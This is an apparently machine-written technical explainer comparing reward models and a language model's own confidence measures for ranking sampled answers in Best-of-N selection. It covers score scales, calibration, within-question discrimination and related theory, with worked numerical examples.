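# Ranking sampled answers with a reward model or with the model's own confidence: cost, score scales and accuracy

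## How a system chooses among several sampled answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one, so it can give different answers to the same question. Developers use this to raise accuracy without further training by having the model answer a question several times and keeping one of the answers. Each sampled answer is called a candidate, and anything that gives each candidate a number for ranking is called a scorer. The simplest procedure, Best-of-N, samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

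A system can score candidates with a reward model, a separately trained network that reads the question and a candidate and outputs a number. It can also use the answering model's own confidence, such as the probability that model gives to its answer being correct. A reward model requires training, memory and running time, while confidence requires little or no extra computation. The choice between them therefore depends on whether confidence picks a correct candidate as often as a reward model does.

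### Coverage and selection accuracy

If a model has probability q of answering a maths question correctly on each independent draw, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is 1 − (1 − q)^k. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this formula for the upper limit on the accuracy of any selection method. For a model that is right one time in five and produces eight answers, the limit is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Picking one of the eight at random gives the right answer only 20% of the time. A majority vote may do worse, because a particular wrong answer that turns up in 30% of draws will usually outnumber the right one.

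Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is right. Selection accuracy is the share for which the chosen candidate is right, so it cannot exceed coverage. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates coverage with little noise by drawing M samples per problem, counting the C correct ones, and computing the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them: 1 − (M − C choose k) / (M choose k). On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Selection accuracy with majority voting or reward models barely improved over the same range. The largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem solved.

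The same shortfall appears in smaller pools. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) drew eight candidates per question from a maths model with 7 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. They chose among them with the reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench, a public test of such models. The system in *GRACE* (2026) answers questions about data tables and picks from four candidates. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems.

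| Source | Candidates | Single draw | Majority vote | Scorer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | – | 66.2% | 67.6% (7B reward model), 69.3% (72B) | 74.7% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 100 | 68.4% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 91.9% |
| *GRACE* | 4 | 62.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% | 77.6% |
| Ma and Zhang | 16 | – | 78.4% | – | 87.7% |

A selector can be judged by the share of the possible gain it captures, which is its accuracy minus single-draw accuracy, divided by coverage minus single-draw accuracy. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* calls this oracle-gap recovery. On the averages reported by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the reward model recovers 4.3 of 23.5 points, or 18%, and the majority vote recovers 16%. The selector in *GRACE* recovers 27%. These selectors therefore miss most of the possible gain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reached 87.7% accuracy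 with a weighted combination of 33 reward models and prompted judges, so the information that separates right candidates from wrong ones exists but is spread across many scorers.

A scorer cannot pick a correct answer that was never sampled. When the majority vote was wrong, Ma and Zhang found the correct answer among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. In the rest, the system would have had to generate new answers.

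### How a reward model produces a score

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary pretrained language model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, developers remove the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and put in its place a small "head" that outputs a single number. In the simplest version the head is linear:

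r(x, y) = ηᵀφ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the candidate, φ(x, y) is the network's internal summary of the two (4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B), and η is a vector of learned weights. An untrained head outputs an arbitrary number, and what that number means after training depends on the labels.

To create preference labels, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss fits scores whose differences predict those choices. To create correctness labels, developers check each answer against a known solution. They then train the network as a classifier, so its output estimates the probability that an answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists final-answer correctness, human preference and task-specific quality among the things a score may represent. The choice of label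 matters when the task is to find the correct answer, since people can prefer a clear, well-written solution that is wrong.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, an early paper on this approach, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on solutions labelled correct or incorrect. They then sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school maths problem and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have.

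An outcome reward model gives the whole response one score, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), outcome models are easier to build but let through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Process models need a label for every step, and human step labels are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also tried automatic labels. They had a model complete each partial solution eight times and counted its last step as good if any completion reached the known answer.

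*VersaPRM* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that turns a solution of k steps into k numbers between 0 and 1. Best-of-N needs one number per candidate, so the step scores must be combined, and the rule for combining them can change the winner. Suppose candidate A has step scores 0.90, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, and candidate B has 0.80 four times. A wins on the product of the scores (0.46 against 0.41), the average (0.84 against 0.80) and the last step (0.90 against 0.80). B wins on the minimum (0.80 against 0.60).

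No single rule for combining step scores suits every model. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that its step is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that a score learned from completions instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point on, so successive scores overlap and the last one already covers the whole solution. In their tests, the last score worked best for models trained on completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies step scores for models trained as yes-or-no classifiers and takes the minimum for models that output arbitrary real numbers.

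The distinction between process and outcome reward models is also less sharp than their definitions suggest. For four openly available process reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. When the step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, such a model behaves much like an outcome reward model.

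### Forms of confidence

Several measures of confidence need only the probabilities that the model computes while it writes. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) compares a number of them. In what follows, pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i, yᵢ is the token drawn there, n is the candidate's length in tokens, and V is the vocabulary size.

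Average log-probability = (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

An answer's average log-probability uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model sampled, and it is high when most of those tokens were likely. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so ranking answers by lowest perplexity gives the same order.

Negative entropy = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j)

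Self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

Negative entropy and self-certainty both use the whole probability distribution at each position, including tokens the model did not draw. Negative entropy is high when the probability is concentrated on few tokens. Self-certainty measures the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution and a uniform one. It is zero when every token is equally likely, and it has no upper limit.

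Negative entropy and self-certainty can rank distributions differently, because entropy weights each token by its probability and self-certainty weights all tokens equally. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, and one distribution is (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and another is (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01). Negative entropy is higher for the first, at −0.59 against −0.79. Self-certainty is higher for the second, at 1.27 against 0.90, even though the model is nearly undecided between two tokens, because the second distribution gives the remaining tokens so little probability. In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all the terms in the self-certainty sum come from tokens that the model would hardly ever sample.

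P(True) takes a different route and asks the model about its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with an answer it had sampled earlier, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read off the probability of "True". Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, use a shorter form. They append the instruction I, "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)", to the question x and the candidate y, and take the probability that the next token is "Yes":

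P(True) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

The prompt's wording and context affect the model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples helped, as did showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them, though the samples helped less with long answers such as programs and written-out maths solutions.

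Agreement among samples is the remaining form. Self-consistency returns the final answer z that the most candidates share:

ŷ = argmax over z of Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = z)

Here yᵢ is the final answer of candidate i, and 1(yᵢ = z) adds one vote if that answer equals z. The winning answer's share of the votes can serve as a confidence score. For example, if five of eight candidates end in 42, the answer 42 gets a score of 0.625.

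Average log-probability, negative entropy and self-certainty need no extra pass through the model, because sampling already produces the probabilities. P(True) needs one short extra pass per candidate. The model can reuse its stored intermediate results for the question and answer, so Huang and colleagues estimate that this pass takes about as much computation as generating 10 tokens. Agreement needs no extra pass, but it gives no useful score until there are several candidates.

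Agreement is also the only one of these measures that requires a final answer software can match across samples, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two essays or two programs will almost never be identical strings, so self-consistency does not apply to them, as Kang and colleagues note. It also cannot choose between a soundly argued solution and an unsound one that end in the same answer.

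### Calibration

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but it need not behave like one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. Of 100 answers scored 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual summary of how far a scorer departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

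ECE = Σₘ sₘ · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where sₘ is the share of all answers that fall in bin m. For 100 answers the sum might run as follows.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 |
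| 100 | | 62 | | ECE = 0.10 |

The result depends partly on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

Best-of-N needs within-question discrimination, meaning that the scorer ranks right candidates above wrong ones for the same question. A low calibration error is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In the example, a scorer that gave all 100 answers the value 0.62 would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for choosing among them. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave every ranking unchanged. Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed threshold, for example to stop sampling when a candidate reaches 0.9.

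### Three complaints about reward models

Huang and colleagues give three reasons for using the model's own confidence instead of a reward model. Reward scores are often unbounded or need normalisation specific to each dataset, which makes it hard to apply one threshold everywhere. Running a second network adds to inference time, and the GPU memory it takes up makes large-scale deployment less efficient. They propose using P(True), after extra training to improve its calibration, and claim that it selects answers about as well as a reward model of the same size.

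The first complaint, about score scales, doesn't apply to every reward model, and it does apply to some confidence measures. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues and process reward models trained as classifiers output probabilities, while self-certainty, a confidence measure, has no upper bound. How serious the complaints about time and memory are depends on the size of the reward model and the length of the candidates. The sections below examine all three complaints and the claim that confidence does about as well as a reward model.

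## What a score can mean: the mathematical argument

The complaint about score scales starts with preference labels, which do not record how good either answer was. The Bradley–Terry loss rests on a statistical model of the same name for ranking things from paired comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, that model sets

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

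Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The Bradley–Terry loss, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) writes out in full, is the average negative logarithm of this probability over all labelled pairs:

Loss(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Training adjusts the network to make this number as small as possible.

### The labels do not fix a zero point

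Suppose every answer to prompt x gets an extra amount c(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt. The gap inside the loss stays the same:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The loss therefore stays the same whatever c(x) is. Liu and colleagues conclude that preference data identify only differences in reward. Developers must either add a normalisation constraint or treat the scores only as rankings.

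Chess ratings have the same property. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (Fujii, 2023) relates Elo ratings to the Bradley–Terry model. New players usually start at 1500, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If two clubs never play each other, adding 300 points to every member's rating in one club would change no prediction about games within either club, so a player rated 1700 in one may be weaker than a player rated 1500 in the other. Each prompt in a preference data set is like a separate club, because people compare answers to the same prompt.

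Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, study how best to set the zero point of the scores when comparisons link all the items. One constraint is enough in that case, and they prove that making the scores sum to zero gives the smallest total variance. They recommend separate analyses for groups with no comparisons between them. By that reasoning, a data set that compares answers only within each of 10,000 prompts needs 10,000 constraints.

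A neural reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, which restricts the sets of values c(x) can take, but the labels don't favor any particular one. In the linear head described earlier, ηᵀφ(x, y), any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. The labels therefore provide no training signal for that feature's weight, even though the weight affects the score of every answer to the prompt.

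### Nothing in the loss limits the gap

If a share p of people prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the best-fitting gap d satisfies σ(d) = p, so d = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Share preferring y⁺ | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | no finite value |

With unanimous labels, the loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss never reaches zero, so a wider gap always fits better. Fujii states the same result for players, where the best-fitting score diverges to infinity for anyone who has won at least once and never lost. Wu and colleagues give the general condition, which dates from 1957. Once a constraint fixes the zero, a unique finite fit exists only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in the second has beaten some item in the first. A prompt with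 two answers and a single label never meets this condition.

In practice the scores stay finite, because training stops and because a network tends to give similar inputs similar scores. Fujii trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits in which the higher digit always won. If the network could read every digit perfectly, fitting these results exactly would require an infinite gap between the scores of any two different digits. But some handwritten digits look alike, and the network's average score was 2.83 for images of a 1 and 6.41 for images of a 2, which implies that the 2 wins 97.3% of the time. The gap between 7 and 8 was only 2.02, although the 8 won just as reliably. The size of a gap therefore depends on how similar the inputs look and how long training runs, as well as on how strongly people prefer one answer.

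The arbitrary zero point and the unlimited range are separate problems. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is finite, but the zero point is still arbitrary. Making the scores for each prompt sum to zero fixes the zero point, but training still widens the gap when everyone prefers the same answer.

### One threshold for two prompts

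Because the scores have no fixed zero, comparing one with a fixed number causes problems. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to a right and a wrong answer for each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap | Preference probability | Accepted at a threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | both |
| B | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0.88 | neither |

Both pairs have the same gap and the same loss, so they fit the training objective equally well. But a threshold of 0 accepts the wrong answer to A and rejects the right answer to B. No single threshold can separate right from wrong for both prompts, because it would have to lie between 1 and 3 for A and between −4 and −2 for B. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes the same criticism of Bradley–Terry scores: they show which response people prefer but don't provide a trusted threshold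 for accepting one. It proposes a model that spreads probability over a fixed set of ratings, which is one of several remedies for the scale problem.

### Best-of-N needs only the order

Best-of-N picks the right answer for both prompts in this example. It compares candidates for one prompt at a time, so it gives the same result after any change to the scores that keeps the candidates in the same order, such as adding 5 to every score or multiplying every score by 10.

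Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a stronger result. They call a reward model perfectly accurate if it orders every pair of answers to a prompt in the same way as their true quality. Their proposition is that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for Best-of-N, for any answering model and any number of candidates. The proof is short:

1. Take any pool of N candidates. The reward model and the true quality put them in the same order.
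2. The candidate with the highest score is therefore one with the highest true quality in the pool.
3. No other scorer can return anything better than the best candidate in the pool.
4. This holds for every pool, so it also holds on average over all the pools that the answering model might produce.

Razin and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, but these steps use only the order of the rewards. The result therefore also holds for unbounded scores whose zero point differs between prompts. When true quality is either right or wrong, selection accuracy equals coverage under an even weaker condition, that a right candidate gets the top score whenever the pool contains one. The order of the remaining candidates doesn't matter.

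Real reward models are far from perfectly accurate. Razin and colleagues trained five with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating a stronger reward model's judgments as the truth. The five correctly ordered 59% to 66% of answer pairs sampled from the study's language model, and 63% to 76% of pairs from a public data set. Best-of-N has to rank answers sampled from the language model. Training on more of these answers raised accuracy on them but lowered it on the public data.

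Best-of-N is also special in that it depends only on the order of the scores. When developers use a reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, the distance between scores affects how fast the language model learns. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order, and the language model trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models.

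### Uses that depend on the numbers themselves

Many systems do more with scores than pick the highest. They may accept an answer only if its score is above a threshold, stop sampling once a candidate scores high enough, weight votes by score, combine several scorers, or decide which questions need more work. The table shows whether two changes to the scores that don't affect Best-of-N's choice can change the result of each of these uses.

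| Use | Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt | Multiplying all of one scorer's scores by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | no effect | no effect |
| Fixed threshold or stopping rule | can change the outcome | can change the outcome |
| Votes weighted by raw scores | can change the outcome | no effect |
| Votes weighted by a softmax of the scores | no effect | can change the outcome |
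| Average of two scorers | no effect | can change the outcome |
| Comparing one prompt with another | can change the outcome | no effect |

A weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer. Suppose two candidates end in 42 and score 1 each, while a third ends in 7 and scores 3. The answer 7 wins by 3 to 2. If we add 2 to every score, 42 wins by 6 to 5, because both of its candidates gain 2. If we instead subtract 5 from every original score, the totals are −8 for 42 and −2 for 7, and each additional vote counts against an answer because all the scores are negative. For this reason, Kang and colleagues give each candidate a number of votes that depends on its rank instead of adding up raw scores.

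Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a softmax, which converts a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of candidate i, and T is the temperature. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the weights, because it cancels in the fraction, but the size of the gaps between scores still matters. In the same example with T = 1, the answer 7 gets about 79% of the weight. With T = 4, the two candidates for 42 together get 55%, so 42 wins. A very high temperature turns the method into a plain majority vote, and a very low one turns it into Best-of-N.

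Adding scores from different scorers raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a verifier gives candidates 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and a Bradley–Terry reward model gives them scores of 3 and 5. Candidate 2 has the higher sum, 5.2 to 3.9. Dividing the reward model's scores by 10 makes candidate 1 the winner, 1.2 to 0.7. The division leaves each scorer's own ranking unchanged, so the choice of units decides the result.

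### Reward and confidence scores by range

The table gives the range of each kind of score, with V for the vocabulary size and N for the number of candidates.

| Score | Computed by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | reward model | −∞ to ∞ |
| Probability that a solution or step is correct | verifier or process reward model trained on right/wrong labels | 0 to 1 |
| Average log-probability | answering model | −∞ to 0 |
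| Negative entropy | answering model | −log V to 0 |
| Self-certainty | answering model | 0 to ∞ |
| P(True) | answering model | 0 to 1 |
| Odds of a "correct" verdict | answering model | 0 to ∞ |
| Winning answer's share of votes | answering model's samples | 1/N to 1 |

The first two rows differ because of their training labels. A right/wrong label applies to a single answer, so it carries information about the level of the score. Suppose a developer converts the scores from the two-prompt example to probabilities with σ and trains on correctness. The loss is −log σ(r) for the right answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for the wrong one. Prompt A's scores of 3 and 1 give a total loss of 1.36, and prompt B's scores of −2 and −4 give 2.15. Scores of 1 and −1, with the same gap, would give 0.63. This loss therefore penalises a misplaced zero, which does not affect the Bradley–Terry loss. If an answer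 is always right, r can still grow without limit, but σ(r) only approaches 1.

Self-certainty has no upper bound because of the logarithm in its formula. With a vocabulary of two tokens and probabilities 1 − ε and ε, it equals −½[log(2(1 − ε)) + log(2ε)], which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Its zero point is a convention. Kang and colleagues note that cross-entropy with the uniform distribution would serve equally well, and it differs from self-certainty by a constant, log V, where V is the vocabulary size. For 100,000 tokens, this constant is about 11.5. They also tested a measure with fixed limits, the sum of the squared token probabilities, which lies between 1/V and 1 at each position.

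A self-assessment score can be bounded or unbounded, depending on the formula. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), the model that wrote an answer also judges it, and the score is the odds ratio, the probability of "correct" divided by the probability of "incorrect". If the two probabilities add up to 1, probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 for "correct" become odds of 9, 99 and 999, and the ranking stays the same. If other tokens have some of the probability, the two rankings can differ. A candidate with 0.4 for "correct" and 0.4 for "incorrect" ranks above one with 0.3 and 0.1 by raw probability, but below it by odds, because its odds are 1 and the other's are 3.

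A score can lie between 0 and 1 without being the probability that an answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) scores the options of a multiple-choice question by log-probability and applies a softmax, which gives each option's share relative to the other options listed. If two wrong candidates have scores of −4 and −6, the same calculation gives the first a share of 0.88. P(True) does estimate the probability that an answer is right, but the estimate can be poor. Kadavath and colleagues got values near 50% when they gave the model no worked examples.

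*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* also compares summed log-probability with the average per token. This choice affects Best-of-N as well, because it can change which candidate wins. For example, a four-token answer whose tokens each had probability 0.80 has a sum of −0.89 and an average of −0.22. An eight-token answer whose tokens each had probability 0.85 has a sum of −1.30 and an average of −0.16. The sum therefore favours the short answer, while the average favours the long one. Dividing by length scales the scores of answers of different lengths by different factors, whereas dividing by a single constant for the whole prompt would scale them all equally.

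What a score can mean therefore depends on the labels and the formula behind it, and not on which model computes it.

### Good calibration without good ranking

Taubenfeld and colleagues show that a calibrated scorer can be useless for selection even when its scores vary from question to question. For example, a model might answer easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard questions 5% of the time, while a scorer gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. These scores match how often the answers are correct, but all candidates for a question get the same score, so Best-of-N can only choose among them at random.

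Other standard measures also fail to reveal the problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports AUROC among other measures of a verifier. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half the questions in the example are easy and half are hard, AUROC over all the answers is 0.95, because the scorer distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

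To measure what selection needs, Taubenfeld and colleagues define within-question discrimination (WQD). For each question q, let R⁺(q) be the set of right candidates and R⁻(q) the set of wrong ones. If s(q, y) is the score of candidate y, then

WQD = (1/M) Σ_q Σ_{y ∈ R⁺(q)} Σ_{y′ ∈ R⁻(q)} 1(s(q, y) > s(q, y′))

M = Σ_q |R⁺(q)| · |R⁻(q)|

M is the number of pairs made of one right and one wrong candidate for the same question, and WQD is the share of those pairs in which the right candidate scores higher. Ties count as 0 in the formula, so the scorer in the example has a WQD of 0. If ties counted as half, its WQD would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

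Taubenfeld and colleagues measured WQD for four kinds of confidence and averaged it over nine models and four reasoning data sets. They also used each kind to weight the votes of 10 sampled responses, and worked out how many responses a plain majority vote would need to reach the same accuracy. "Calibration error" is the expected calibration error after they fitted a temperature to the confidence scores.

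| Form of confidence | Calibration error | WQD | Saving in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated form of confidence was the least useful, while ranking the four methods by WQD matched their order of usefulness. But four methods are too few to establish a general rule, and the most useful one, P(True), had the second-lowest calibration error. The WQD values were also modest. Even P(True) scored the wrong candidate at least as high as the right one in more than a third of pairs, so much of its benefit in this test came from combining many weak signals in a vote.

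WQD does not translate directly into selection accuracy. Suppose one of eight candidates is right, and the scorer places it above six of the seven wrong ones. It has ordered 86% of the pairs correctly, but Best-of-N returns a wrong answer. WQD also gives the most weight to questions whose candidates are evenly split between right and wrong. With 30 candidates, a question with 15 right ones contributes 225 pairs, while a question with one contributes 29. A majority vote fails on the second kind of question, and a good scorer could help most there.

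Selection can also spoil calibration. Suppose 100 candidates score 0.9 and 90 of them are right, which is perfect calibration at that score. The 90 right answers come from 15 easy questions, six from each, and the 10 wrong answers come from 10 hard questions, one from each. If 0.9 is the highest score on every question, Best-of-N returns 25 answers with that score, and only 15 of them, or 60%, are right. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* therefore computes a separate calibration error for the selected answers. A system that applies a threshold after selection needs this separate error.

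### Whether a model's own score can match an outside verifier

The Best-of-N proposition applies to any scorer, so confidence would be optimal if it always ranked correct candidates above incorrect ones. Theory can also help explain what happens when a scorer makes mistakes and what confidence needs to work.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts or rejects each candidate, after which the system returns a random accepted one. The model is right with probability p on each draw. The checker accepts a right candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. A draw is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of returning a right answer from N independent draws is

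success = (a / s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is the share of accepted candidates that are right. In the earlier example, where the model is right one time in five and draws eight candidates, coverage was 83%. A checker with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gives a success rate of 63%, and extra draws could not raise it above 69%. Reducing f to 0.01 raises the success rate to 78% and the limit to 96%.

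The formula is the same for a reward model with a threshold and for a model that judges its own answers. In this setting, a reward model can do better only if it has a higher τ or a lower f. Asking the same checker repeatedly helps little, because its verdicts on one candidate are not independent. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random one, so with many draws its success depends on whether right or wrong candidates get the highest scores.

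Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the use of a model's own likelihood to score its responses. Their theorems use the log-probability of the whole response as the score. They use the term "sharpening" for shifting a model towards the responses it is most certain about. They argue that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, but can make existing knowledge easier to reach. Finding the most likely response can be computationally very hard, while computing the probability of a given response is easy.

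How much sampling this takes depends on the probability π(y\*|x) that the model gives to its most likely response, y\*. The key quantity is the average of its inverse over prompts:

C = E[1 / π(y\*(x) | x)]

If the most likely response has a probability of 1%, then 100 samples include it 63% of the time and 300 samples include it 95% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues prove a lower limit for any algorithm that learns only by sampling responses and reading their probabilities. To train a model that gives y\* more than half the probability on all but a share ε of prompts, it needs in the worst case a number of samples of at least the order of

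C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

where |Π| is the number of models in the class under consideration. They also show that picking the most likely of N samples and fine-tuning on the winners comes close to this limit, assuming that the class contains a model able to reproduce those winners. This method works however narrowly y\* leads the runner-up, because it uses only the order of the probabilities. Their reinforcement-learning method uses the values themselves, so its guarantees need a minimum lead and a limit on how extreme the log-probabilities can get.

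All of these results concern reaching the most likely response. That this response is also a good one is an explicit assumption, and it can fail even for a model that is usually right. Suppose a model has 60 different correct ways to write out a solution, each with a probability of 1%, one wrong solution with a probability of 5%, and 35 other wrong solutions with a probability of 1% each. A single draw is right 60% of the time. With 50 draws, the 5% solution turns up 92% of the time and is selected whenever it does, because it has the highest probability. More sampling therefore makes the result worse, while a majority vote on the final answer would usually be right.

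In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang, Block and colleagues found that choosing the most likely of 50 responses often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Likelihood is therefore often useful for choosing an answer, but a comparison with greedy decoding cannot show whether a reward model would have been more useful.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves the best-known theorem in favour of verifiers. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a model to make good use of a budget of H tokens per answer. A verifier-free method imitates n correct solutions from an expert. A verifier-based method samples n solutions from the model, gets a correctness label for each, trains a verifier on those labels, and then tunes the model to score well on that verifier. The reward is the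 number of tokens left in the budget when the model reaches the right answer, so faster solutions get a higher reward.

The theorem needs two conditions. Heterogeneity means that the model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how many tokens they need. Anti-concentration means that the model has a reasonable chance of sampling a solution that earns clearly more than its average. Under heterogeneity, any verifier-free method can fall short of the best expert by order H/√n, because it has to imitate both slow and fast solutions. Under anti-concentration, the verifier-based method falls short by at most order H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the difference grows as √H. When H and n are both 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Setlur and colleagues found that common pretrained models meet both conditions, and the gap also grew with the token budget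 in their tests on mathematics problems.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) summarises this work as a proof that verifier-based methods outperform verifier-free ones. "Verifier-free" here means imitating an expert's solutions without any score, so the theorem does not cover ranking candidates by confidence or how that compares with using a reward model. Setlur and colleagues count a single model that both generates and verifies as verifier-based, so by their definitions a model trained on correctness labels to judge its own answers would be in the same category as a separate reward model.

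The verifier has an advantage in the theorem because it learns from labelled solutions, and the bound on its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of labelled solutions, n, grows. Confidence read from a model without this training has no comparable guarantee, and sharpening relies on the assumption that likely responses are good. Under either theory, confidence could still rank candidates as well as a reward model on a particular task, but neither predicts how often this will happen.

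## Putting scores on a common scale

Suppose two candidates end in answer X and score −1 each, while a third ends in answer Y and scores −1.5. If a system adds up the scores for each answer, Y wins, by −1.5 to −2. If it first adds 3 to every score, X wins, by 4 to 1.5. Bradley–Terry training allows either set of scores, and Best-of-N picks a candidate for X both times. A system needs to fix the scale before it uses scores in a vote, compares them with a threshold or combines them with scores from another scorer.

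### Reference answers and changes to training

One remedy is to subtract the average score of K reference answers to the same prompt:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/K) Σₖ r(x, yₖ)

Subtracting the reference score cancels any constant that belongs to the prompt. The centred scores can still reveal a bad pool, because they are all negative when every candidate scores below the references. But the choice of references affects the vote. In the opening example, a weak reference that scores −2 turns the scores into 1, 1 and 0.5, so X wins, while a strong reference that scores 0 leaves them unchanged, so Y wins. The method needs references of similar quality for every prompt, and a system answering a new question rarely has them.

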